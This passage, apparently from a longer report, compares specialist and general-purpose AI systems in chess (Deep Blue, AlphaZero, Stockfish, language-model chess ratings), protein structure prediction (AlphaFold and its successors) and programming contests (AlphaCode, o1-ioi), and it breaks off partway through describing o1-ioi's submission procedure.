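IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997. Like nearly every strong chess program of its time, it combined a search with an evaluation function. The search plays out possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. The evaluation function scores the position at the end of each sequence of moves, and the program works back from these scores, assuming that each side picks its best move. Alpha-beta pruning saves much of the work by skipping the remaining replies to a move once one reply has refuted it.

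*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a machine with extensive chess knowledge built in. Its evaluation function added up the values of about 8,000 features, most of which the team created or tuned by hand. One table scored rooks by whether pawns blocked their file (column), who guarded its far end and how close it was to the centre. A special rule gave a rook about half credit for a blocked file if the blocking pawn might be able to capture an enemy pawn, and this proved critical in the second game against Kasparov. Four grandmasters prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions. A database of 700,000 grandmaster games guided the machine's play in positions the book didn't cover, and other databases recorded whether each position with five or fewer pieces was lost.

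Deep Blue had 480 special-purpose chips, which together examined an average of 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the match. In ordinary chess software, an evaluation function that uses more features takes longer to compute, so the program examines fewer positions and may play worse overall. Deep Blue avoided this problem by running the evaluation in hardware, where it took the same time however many features it used.

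Sutton's essay presents the 1997 match as a victory for massive search, but the Deep Blue team's account also emphasizes the evaluation function. After an earlier version lost to Kasparov by 4 to 2 in 1996, the designers decided that the search was good enough and spent "the vast majority" of their time before the rematch on the evaluation function. They also more than doubled the number of chips, so it's hard to say which change mattered more. When they automatically tuned the values for pawns sheltering the king, they found that their own settings had been systematically too low.

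### How AlphaZero learns

DeepMind's original AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started by imitating human games. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned Go from self-play alone. Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) presented AlphaZero, a more general version that also learned chess and shogi.

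Each program has a single neural network that takes a position s and outputs a list p of probabilities, one for each move, and a value v between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The network's parameters, θ, start out random, so its outputs are useless at first. Training then repeats three steps.

**Search.** Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations of what programmers call Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position that the network hasn't evaluated yet. The network evaluates it, and the program uses the result to update the average value of every move along the line. To choose which line to follow, the program takes the move a with the highest value of

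Q(s, a) + k × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through that move. P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N(s) is the total for all moves from that position. The constant k controls how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have worked well so far, and the second favours moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried.

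Suppose k is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has had 79 visits, with an average value of 0.3 and a network probability of 0.5, so its total is 0.3 + 0.5 × 10/80, or about 0.36. Move B has had 9 visits, with an average value of 0.1 and a network probability of 0.3, so its total is 0.1 + 0.3 × 10/10, or 0.4. The search tries B next, even though B has a lower average value. If B's average stays at 0.1 for two more visits, A's total will again be higher than B's.

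The program plays both sides, choosing each move with probability proportional to how often its search visited that move. Random noise ensures that it also tries unfamiliar moves. The rules of the game determine the final result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

**Learning.** The program adjusts θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²,

where π is the share of the search's visits that each move received. The first term measures how badly the network predicted the result. If it gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is 0.64. The second term shrinks as the network's probabilities approach the search's. The third discourages very large parameters, and c sets its weight.

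No step in the loop depends on anything specific to chess. The loop works because a search that looks ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Once the network has learned to predict what the search would choose, the next search starts from better guesses and finds even better moves.

### What people still supplied

AlphaZero had the complete rules of each game, and its search used them to generate positions and recognise the end of a game. People also designed the tree search, the network and the encoding of the board. In chess, the network received 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares, which showed where each type of piece stood over the last eight positions and recorded details such as castling rights. Its output covered 4,672 conceivable moves. When Silver and colleagues tried a different encoding of chess moves, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost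 the same, so AlphaZero's strength doesn't seem to have come from clever encoding.

DeepMind also scaled the exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game and stopped games that went on too long. Otherwise the settings were the same for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its value, but AlphaZero did not use it because chess and shogi lack that symmetry. AlphaZero was also given no piece values, opening book or endgame tables.

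DeepMind's MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in 2019, searches with a learned model instead of the game's rules. The model turns a position into an internal state and predicts how each move would change that state. MuZero must still be given the legal moves in the actual position and the result of the game. DeepMind reported that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. People still designed the search and trained the system separately for each game.

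### The matches

Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, using 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs) to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Each trained program then played 100 games at one minute per move. The chess program played Stockfish, the champion chess engine of 2016, and the shogi program played Elmo, the champion shogi program of 2017.

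| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Training time | Self-play games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 | 9 hours | 44 million |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 12 hours | 24 million |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days' training | 60 | – | 40 | 34 hours | 21 million |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training. Training was this fast partly because many chips ran at once. Nine hours on 5,000 chips amounts to 45,000 chip-hours. During games AlphaZero searched far more selectively than Stockfish, examining about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's tree search suits neural networks because it averages many evaluations, so their errors tend to cancel, whereas alpha-beta search can pass the largest error up to the top of the tree.

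Chess programmers, including Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to the conditions of its match against AlphaZero. A fixed minute per move stopped Stockfish from saving time for difficult positions. It had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined, which is little for a program running 64 threads. The version used was also a year old. The hardware was hard to compare, since AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and Stockfish on ordinary processors.

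DeepMind answered most of this in a 2018 paper in *Science*. It gave each side three hours plus 15 seconds a move, and gave Stockfish more memory than before. Over 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest. The two programs still ran on different hardware, but by then there was little doubt that AlphaZero was stronger than the 2016 version of Stockfish. The Go result is weaker evidence that AlphaZero was the strongest program, because its 2017 opponent was a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, and DeepMind's best version had trained for much longer.

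Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson, who thought one narrow game showed little about general intelligence. The results are good evidence for a narrower claim about superhuman machines, that a general learning algorithm can beat programs built on decades of expert design, at least where the rules are exact and practice games are quick and easy to generate.

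A program can be superhuman on average and still lose to particular opponents. In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in over 97% of games, though amateurs could beat the adversary. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and trained new adversaries that beat all three.

### Stockfish's neural network

Volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program based on AlphaZero's design, and for a while it was as good as any. It was the reigning champion of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) when it met Stockfish in a 2020 rematch, according to *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*. Stockfish, which still used a hand-written evaluation function, won 53.5 to 46.5. The same year, Leela beat Stockfish 106 to 94 in the final of a rival championship, as Doggers reported in *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In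 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*.

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, using a design Yu Nasu had invented for shogi. Earlier programs that combined networks with alpha-beta search had lost to programs with hand-written evaluation functions because the networks were too slow. Nasu's design avoids this problem by using inputs that record where the pieces stand relative to the king. Most moves change only a few inputs, so the program can update the first and largest layer instead of recomputing it. The remaining layers are tiny, so the whole network runs quickly on an ordinary processor.

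The developers first trained the network on scores from Stockfish's own search, and later also on data from Leela's games. In 2023 they deleted what was left of the hand-written evaluation. They kept the search, with its many chess-specific rules about which lines to extend and which to cut short. Today's Stockfish therefore combines a learned evaluation, which replaced the part grandmasters used to supply, with a search that programmers still refine.

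The hybrid, Stockfish, has done better than Leela. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists twelve consecutive season titles for Stockfish up to April 2026. Stockfish beat Leela by 57.5 to 42.5 in the 2025 final. In 2026 Leela missed the final, and Stockfish beat a newcomer, Reckless, by 59 to 41. In a forum thread, *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, Blass (2026) points out that Leela had scored higher than Reckless did in each of its last six finals. Leela also scored 50% against Stockfish in the 2026 qualifying division, though Blass discounts this because the two played few games.

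Chess players measure such gaps in Elo points. A player rated d points below an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) per game, so a 100-point deficit means about 36%. Leela's 42.5% in 2025 corresponds to a deficit of roughly 50 points. Hardware may explain some of this deficit, since Leela needs graphics processors and Stockfish doesn't. Both programs are hundreds of points above any human. A general algorithm was enough to beat every person, though specialist engineering seems to decide which engine wins the championship.

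### Language models at the chessboard

General-purpose language models are much weaker at chess. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 of them, first against a player that picks legal moves at random. Models without special training in reasoning won only 0.7% of these games on average. They lost 71.9% by failing to follow instructions, such as by repeatedly giving invalid moves, even though they could ask for a list of legal ones. Reasoning models won 45.4%. Against a real engine, the best rating was about 758, slightly above average for an online player, achieved by OpenAI's o3 at a low effort setting. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 models, and none could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur.

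Newer models do better. ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* estimates ratings on the scale of the chess site Lichess. These are some of its figures from mid-November 2026, with effort settings in brackets:

| Model | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | Nov 2026 | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
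| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (medium) | Feb 2026 | 2037 | 1923 to 2152 | 60 | 99.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | Sep 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | Sep 2026 | 1783 | 1410 to 2156 | 4 | 98.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Sep 2023 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | Apr 2026 | 378 | 258 to 498 | 38 | 97.2% |
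| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 86.9% |

The site converts the top model's rating to about 2132 on the international scale, which is the level of a strong club player and below the 2500 needed to become a grandmaster. The site is anonymous and the model had played only 13 games, so its exact rank is very uncertain, but the estimate of club-level play is probably right.

Models now rarely attempt illegal moves, but they still do it more often than human club players, who almost never do. If 99.5% of a model's first attempts are legal and errors are independent, it has about an 18% chance of attempting at least one illegal move in a 40-move game. At 99.8%, the chance is about 8%.

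GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, ranks above most later models on the site, while GPT-5.5 ranks about level with a player that moves at random, whose rating the site fixes at 400. This order would be surprising if chess skill simply followed from general ability. Perhaps some models saw many more chess games in training, but outsiders can't check. Test conditions also matter, as Kolasani and colleagues found when they varied the prompt and conversation format.

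*LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026) gives Stockfish 17.1 a rating of 3,653 on a list for engines. That is about 1,500 points above the best language model, which would score roughly one point in 5,600 games at that gap. The comparison is only rough, because engine lists and human ratings are based on different players. When Google launched a chess contest for language models in 2025, it conceded in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that Stockfish and AlphaZero would beat every frontier model "without a doubt", and the newer ratings are consistent with that.

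### A general algorithm and its specialists

Each AlphaZero network specialized in one game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. Board games therefore support the claim about general learning algorithms, which produced superhuman specialists, but not the stronger claim about general-purpose models, since no broadly trained system has replaced those specialists.

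The language models' weakness at chess doesn't seem to come from the kind of network they use. *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* also lists a DeepMind transformer, the same kind of network, that reached 2,895 without search. It had only 270 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's, but DeepMind trained it entirely on chess. Its training data consisted of positions that Stockfish had already evaluated, so it didn't learn from scratch. Chess training had a milder effect in *ChessArena*, where fine-tuning brought a model of 8 billion parameters close to much larger reasoning models.

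Another option is to attach a specialist system to a language model. Princeton researchers did this in October 2026 with Queen, which joins a 4-billion-parameter language model to a network from Leela. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), Queen has a rating of 2697 and can explain its moves in words. Leela's network alone rates 2987, so adding the language model lowered the rating by about 290 points. Without the network, the language model rates 514 and lost all 32 of its games, which shows that Queen's chess ability comes from the network.

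A general-purpose model might still reach superhuman strength at chess if a company trained it hard enough on the game, but there is little commercial reason to try because Stockfish is free. The current ratings therefore measure skill that models pick up mostly as a by-product of other training. Even that skill has improved quickly, by about 900 points on ChessBenchLLM's scale between o3 and Gemini 4 Carbon. A model can also write a chess engine instead of choosing the moves itself. According to Báo Mới's *Google DeepMind và OpenAI đối mặt thách thức giải mã cờ vua*, models with enough time and permission to use code can produce an engine of about grandmaster strength.

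## Predicting protein structure

AlphaZero could produce its own training data because the rules of chess determine who has won. Researchers can't do this for proteins, because confirming a predicted shape takes a laboratory experiment. DeepMind nevertheless achieved one of AI's clearest successes in predicting protein structure, using a neural network whose design contained a lot of knowledge about proteins. Over the next five years, DeepMind and others removed much of that knowledge from later systems, and the results give some idea of how much of it the task required.

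### The task and the contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Myoglobin, for example, stores oxygen in muscle. Its shape creates a pocket for an iron-containing molecule that can bind and release oxygen, as Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* explains. The prediction task is to work out the position of every atom from the sequence of amino acids.

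Biologists can read a protein's sequence cheaply, but measuring its shape takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that around 100,000 unique proteins had known structures, out of billions of known sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. Drug designers want the missing structures because most drugs work by fitting into a particular site on a protein.

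Since 1994, researchers have measured progress with a contest held every two years called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). The organisers find laboratories that are about to solve a protein's structure and release its sequence before anyone publishes the structure. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental result. Nobody can train on the answers, and every system faces the same test at the same time, which is rare in comparisons of AI systems. More than 100 research centres took part in the 2026 round, according to CASP (2026).

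To calculate the main score, GDT, the assessors lay the predicted backbone over the real one and find what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. GDT is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 60%, 80%, 90% and 98% scores 82. Another common measure, the TM-score, runs from 0 to 1 and adjusts for the length of the protein.

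Prediction accuracy improved slowly from the mid-1990s until 2016, and difficult proteins remained intractable, according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*. The first version of AlphaFold won the 2018 contest with a clear improvement. For the 2020 contest, CASP14, DeepMind replaced it with a completely different design.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

Before AlphaFold 2's network runs, ordinary search software looks for proteins related to the target, mostly from other species, and lines up their sequences in a multiple sequence alignment. One of the databases DeepMind searched contained 2.2 billion protein sequences. The alignment contains clues to the target's shape because, if two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other advantageous. Positions that change together over evolution are therefore probably close together in space. If any related proteins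 have known structures, the software also retrieves a few of those structures, called templates.

The network has a second table, the pair representation, with an entry for every pair of amino acids. Each entry encodes the network's current information about their relative positions. For a chain of 300 amino acids, the table has 90,000 entries. Each of the network's 48 successive blocks passes information between the alignment and the pair table.

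The entries have to be consistent with one another. If A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can be at most 11 Å apart. AlphaFold 2 therefore updates each pair using the entries that connect both of its members to a third amino acid. In simplified form, one of these triangle updates is

z(i, j) ← z(i, j) + f(Σ a(i, k) × b(j, k)), summed over every amino acid k.

Here z(i, j) is the entry for the pair i and j, the network calculates a and b from the entries for the other two sides of the triangle, and f is a small learned layer. The update puts the relevant entries together, which makes the geometric rule easier to learn but doesn't enforce it. It also takes a lot of computation, since 300 amino acids give 27 million combinations of i, j and k.

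The structure module then turns the two tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece with its own position and orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves them in steps. It doesn't have to keep the chain connected along the way, so all the pieces can move at once. The module's calculations give the same shape whichever way the protein is turned, so the network doesn't have to learn this from examples. Finally, a physics program corrects impossible bonds, although this doesn't make the prediction more accurate.

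In the last component, recycling, the program feeds its output back into the network, making four passes in total. The right shape appears within the first few blocks for some proteins, but the network kept rearranging the structure of ORF8, a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, through nearly all of its blocks.

| Component | Knowledge of proteins or geometry | Standard deep learning |
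|---|---|---|
| Alignments and templates | Related proteins have similar shapes, and touching positions mutate together | Attention (learned weighting of inputs), and practice at filling in hidden entries, as in language models |
| Pair table and triangle updates | Distances must fit together in three dimensions | Attention, adapted to triangles |
| Structure module | Rigid backbone pieces, and a shape that doesn't depend on the viewing angle | Attention, trained together with the rest of the network |
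| Recycling | None | Repeated refinement, related to methods in computer vision |

The knowledge built into AlphaFold is different in kind from Deep Blue's 8,000 chess features. DeepMind's designers arranged the calculation to suit a chain folding in space, but the network learned what good structures look like. Jumper and colleagues point out that it builds hydrogen bonds correctly without being given a function to score them.

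### The CASP14 result and the ablations

At CASP14, AlphaFold 2's median error in backbone position was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å), while the next best method's was 2.8 Å. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 in the contest's overall ranking and the runner-up scored 92.1. Most of AlphaFold 2's predictions were about as accurate as experimentally determined structures. Its rivals were expert teams with their own software, so the margin is good evidence that it was better than the best human specialists at the time.

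Researchers test which components matter by ablation, which means removing one and retraining the system. Jumper and colleagues did this for many parts of AlphaFold 2 and found that a variety of mechanisms contributed to its accuracy. The network uses two kinds of triangle update, and it still produced accurate structures with only one of them, though using both was more accurate. Abramson, Adler and colleagues later reported in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (2024) that removing most of the structure module's complexity reduced accuracy only modestly.

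The evidence for alignments is stronger. Accuracy falls substantially when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, but having more than 100 adds little. Jumper and colleagues also repeated their predictions for the CASP14 proteins without some of the sequence databases. Leaving out one large database lowered GDT by 0.4 points and leaving out another lowered it by 0.7, but leaving out both lowered it by 6.1, so each can mostly make up for the loss of the other.

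One of the most useful techniques was not specific to proteins. DeepMind had an early version of the network predict structures for 355,993 sequences, then trained the final version on a mixture of these predictions (three quarters of the examples) and structures determined by experiment. This considerably improved accuracy.

### Successors with less built-in knowledge

In *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model*, Lin, Akin and colleagues at Meta tried replacing the alignments with a model trained on protein sequences. Their models, with up to 15 billion parameters, learned to fill in hidden amino acids, much as a language model predicts missing words, and the larger ones encoded more about three-dimensional structure. Their folding system, ESMFold, takes its evolutionary information from such a model instead of from a database search, which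 makes it much faster. It still uses a pair table and triangle updates like AlphaFold 2's.

DeepMind simplified its design in AlphaFold 3, partly so that the system could handle DNA, RNA and drug molecules as well as proteins. Abramson and colleagues cut the processing of alignments to four small blocks and replaced the structure module with diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. In training, the network receives atoms whose positions contain random noise and learns to recover the true positions. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps. DeepMind found that the network no longer needed built-in knowledge about rotation. But DeepMind kept the 48 blocks that process the pair table largely unchanged, so a major part of the protein-specific design remained.

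Wang, Lu and colleagues at Apple (2025) went furthest in *SimpleFold*. They removed the alignments, the pair table and the triangle updates, and used standard transformer blocks of the kind found in language and image models. They trained the network to turn noise into atomic positions, using a method closely related to diffusion, and randomly rotated the training examples to teach it that orientation doesn't matter.

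Wang and colleagues compared SimpleFold with earlier systems on two sets of proteins, the harder of which is CASP14. AlphaFlow and ESMFlow are versions of AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold that other researchers retrained to generate a range of possible structures, as SimpleFold does. The table gives average TM-scores.

| System | Alignments | Triangle updates | Trained to generate a range | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
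|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | yes | yes | no | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| AlphaFlow | yes | yes | yes | 0.840 | 0.740 |
| ESMFold | no | yes | no | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| ESMFlow | no | yes | yes | 0.818 | 0.627 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | no | no | yes | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | no | no | yes | 0.803 | 0.611 |

The largest SimpleFold comes within about 3% of AlphaFold 2 on the easier set but is about 15% behind on CASP14. SimpleFold's lack of triangle updates probably doesn't explain the gap, because ESMFold has them and does slightly worse on CASP14. SimpleFold and ESMFold both use a protein language model instead of alignments, so evolutionary information looks like the more important difference. The type of training may also matter, since AlphaFold 2 lost about 0.1 on CASP14 when researchers turned it into AlphaFlow. Wang and colleagues suggest that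 tests with a single correct answer favour systems trained to give a single answer.

The comparison is imperfect because CASP14 was a blind test for AlphaFold 2 but not for the later systems, whose developers could see the answers while they worked. SimpleFold also still relies on knowledge about proteins, through Meta's protein language model, an extra training objective that rewards correct distances between nearby atoms, and reference shapes for amino acids from chemistry software.

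AlphaFold 3 is not in Apple's table, so its accuracy can't be compared with that of the other models. In DeepMind's own tests on newer structures, it predicted single proteins more accurately than the previous AlphaFold version built for protein complexes. It was still less accurate on proteins with few known relatives.

### How the later systems depend on AlphaFold's predictions

SimpleFold's largest model learned from about 160,000 experimental structures and almost 9 million predicted ones. Fewer than 2% of the structures in the main stage of training came from experiments. The predictions came from public databases that other researchers had filled using AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. ESMFold itself learned partly from about 12 million structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, so its predictions also depend partly on AlphaFold 2.

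AlphaFold 3 used its predecessor's predictions for a narrower purpose. Some parts of proteins have no fixed shape, and the diffusion network tended to generate plausible but false structures for them. An earlier AlphaFold had predicted long loose loops in these regions. DeepMind added those predictions to the training data, which greatly reduced the problem.

SimpleFold therefore shows that a fairly general architecture can learn to do most of what AlphaFold 2 does with the help of AlphaFold 2's predictions, but not that it could have done so without them. When Wang and colleagues trained a medium-sized SimpleFold on different amounts of data, accuracy tended to rise as they added predicted structures to the experimental ones. Jumper and colleagues had argued that the geometry built into AlphaFold 2 helped it learn far more efficiently from limited data. Built-in knowledge of proteins partly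 made up for the shortage of examples, and AlphaFold 2 then produced enough new examples to make some of that knowledge unnecessary.

Sutton's bitter lesson would predict something like this. But if "most straightforward" means first to arrive, the system with the protein-specific design won.

### The Protein Data Bank

All of these systems depend on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures. It contained about 170,000 structures when DeepMind built AlphaFold 2, according to Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*. The archive's American managers have estimated that replacing a structure would cost around $100,000 on average. At that rate, replacing the collection, which DeepMind got for free, would cost about $17 billion. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, stresses that AlphaFold was built on decades of this experimental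 work.

Few fields have a resource like the Protein Data Bank. Each entry pairs a protein's sequence with its precise shape, and all entries share a format. Journals have long required researchers to deposit their structures, so the collection includes work from competing laboratories. Billions of unlabelled sequences add evolutionary evidence, and CASP provides a trustworthy test. A company that wanted an equally accurate predictor in a field without these resources might have to spend far more on collecting answers than on designing a network.

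The archive has relatively few structures of proteins bound to drug molecules, and systems trained on it are less accurate when a drug molecule is unfamiliar. IRIB News' *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد*, citing *Nature*, reports that a group of drug companies trained OpenFold3, an open-source system modelled on AlphaFold 3, on more than 20,000 of their private structures. The resulting model was much more accurate than models trained only on public data because it had more examples of the right kind. Better architectures had not made up for the shortage of these examples.

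Most entries also show a protein in only one shape, although proteins move. Abramson and colleagues found that running AlphaFold 3 repeatedly doesn't reproduce the range of shapes a protein takes in solution. One protein is open on its own and closed when bound to a drug, but AlphaFold 3 always predicted the closed shape, with or without the drug.

### The leading systems in 2026

The original task was nearly solved by the 2024 contest, CASP16. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that the entrants together got the overall fold of every target right. In *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) saw barely any room to improve backbone predictions for single proteins. The remaining difficulties are mostly in fine details and in complexes of several molecules.

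Specialist systems still lead in protein structure prediction. Mao and Yang (2026) reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories at CASP17 in November 2026, including single proteins and complexes with antibodies. The team's program, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects the best of their candidate structures. The news came from the supercomputer centre itself, which had an interest in emphasising its victories.

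Scientists can choose from many specialist systems. Understanding AI reports that drug companies have helped pay for OpenFold because DeepMind restricts AlphaFold 3's trained model to certain non-commercial purposes. Tamarind Bio's *Structure Prediction*, a list of programs the company runs for customers, also includes Boltz-2, Chai-1 and ESMFold2. For many proteins, scientists don't need to run a program, because the public AlphaFold database already holds more than 200 million predictions. According to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*, researchers have now added almost two million protein complexes.

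General-purpose models can predict structures to some extent. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, December 2026) tested whether coding agents, language models that write and run programs, could predict protein structures on their own within a fixed time. They did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, but their accuracy dropped sharply without the databases, which suggests that they rely heavily on looking up related proteins. They were also barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts. Specialist systems such as AlphaFold 2 and its successors are much better at this because they give each prediction a confidence score that tracks its real accuracy.

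An agent that may use any software can take the easier option of running a specialist system. In the Virtual Lab, a project that Stanford researchers described in 2024, language-model agents planned the design of small antibodies against new variants of the coronavirus. They chose AlphaFold-Multimer and one of Meta's protein language models, along with an older physics-based program. The general model contributed planning and code, and the specialist systems predicted the structures.

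Engadget reported in 2026 that Google had disbanded its AlphaFold team and reassigned some members to Gemini, its general-purpose model. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. These moves are some evidence of where the companies expect the largest returns, but they don't show that Gemini can predict protein structures. Predicting the structure of single proteins is nearly solved, so Google may have had less to gain from another specialist model.

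### Whether one system should fold proteins and laundry

Goldfeder and colleagues call AlphaFold an archetypal success of specialisation and attribute its gains to "task-specific training and architectural choices". The training focuses the system on one task, while the architecture builds in domain knowledge. Since they accept the bitter lesson, their case for specialisation depends on the focus.

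The later systems support them on this point. SimpleFold omits most of the protein-specific architecture but was still trained only on proteins. No leading system learned to predict structures as a by-product of general training.

AlphaFold 3 is less specialised than many of the tools it replaced, but Abramson and colleagues report that it did substantially better than strong specialised methods in all but one category. It beat programs built only to fit drug molecules into proteins, and others built only for complexes of proteins with DNA or RNA. For RNA on its own, it was less accurate than the best CASP15 entry, which had help from human experts. Handling many types of molecule clearly didn't prevent the improvement, but it may not have caused it, because AlphaFold 3's design was also new.

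During training, some of AlphaFold 3's abilities peaked early and began to decline while others were still improving. The developers thought the network was probably memorising the few training examples for those abilities, so they adjusted how often each kind of example was used. This is a practical difficulty in training one system on several tasks, but the developers could manage it.

Proteins and drug molecules obey the same chemistry, but learning to fold a shirt wouldn't obviously teach a network anything about either. Goldfeder and colleagues are probably right that a system trained on both proteins and laundry would predict protein structure less accurately than a specialist, although nobody has run the experiment. They also allow that the joint system might match the specialist if it developed specialised parts internally, which makes their prediction hard to refute. Adding scientific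 text or general chemistry to the protein data would be a more informative experiment, since either could plausibly help.

Low cost is another reason to build a specialist model for predicting protein structure. Training AlphaFold 2 took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, or roughly 34,000 core-hours, not counting the failed experiments and years of salaries that preceded it. The experimental structures it learned from were free. Because a specialist costs so little to train, a general model would save little money even if it could predict structures equally well.

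## Programming contests

Specialist systems have had serious general-purpose rivals in programming contests, but never in protein structure prediction. OpenAI built a specialist system for one contest in 2024, then tested a more general successor on the same problems within six months and published both results.

Contestants write programs to solve problems stated in words. Software runs each program on hidden test inputs, and the program must answer correctly within limits on time and memory. School students compete individually at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), and university students compete in teams of three at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). The website Codeforces holds frequent contests and rates its users on a scale like the Elo scale in chess. Because grading is automatic, these contests suit reinforcement learning.

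### AlphaCode's million attempts

DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) was the first system to perform about as well as a typical contestant. Both its training and its use were specialized for contests. DeepMind trained it on public code and then on contest problems. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), AlphaCode and its successor, AlphaCode 2, generated up to a million programs per problem and used a hand-engineered strategy to choose ten to submit. AlphaCode 2 solved nearly twice as many problems as AlphaCode and reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) attributes the improvement to stronger models, more fine-tuning and a learned ranking of the programs.

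This approach suits a model that is nearly always wrong. If one attempt in 10,000 is correct, a million attempts contain about 100 correct programs, and the difficulty is finding one of them in ten tries.

### How o1-ioi worked

OpenAI's o1 was a general-purpose reasoning model that could run code while it worked. To make o1-ioi, OpenAI trained o1 further with reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, emphasizing C++ and the olympiad's submission format. Engineers then designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit.

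OpenAI's four-step procedure depended on the olympiad's scoring rules. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks. One subtask might limit the input to 100 numbers, so a slow program is good enough, while another allows 200,000. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem, and they keep their best score on each subtask.

1. Engineers made a separate version of the problem for each subtask, leaving out the other subtasks, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each version.
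2. The model wrote software to generate random test inputs, and more software to check that the inputs obeyed the subtask's limits. The procedure ran every program on 256 of these inputs and put programs in the same cluster if all their outputs matched.
3. It scored each program using a learned scoring function, its errors on the generated inputs and its failures on the public examples. A cluster's score was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for each submission already made from that cluster. Engineers tuned the weights on problems from earlier olympiads.
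4. It took the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest, and submitted the best program from the best cluster. Once it had solved an easy subtask, it discarded any program for a harder one that gave different answers on the easy inputs.

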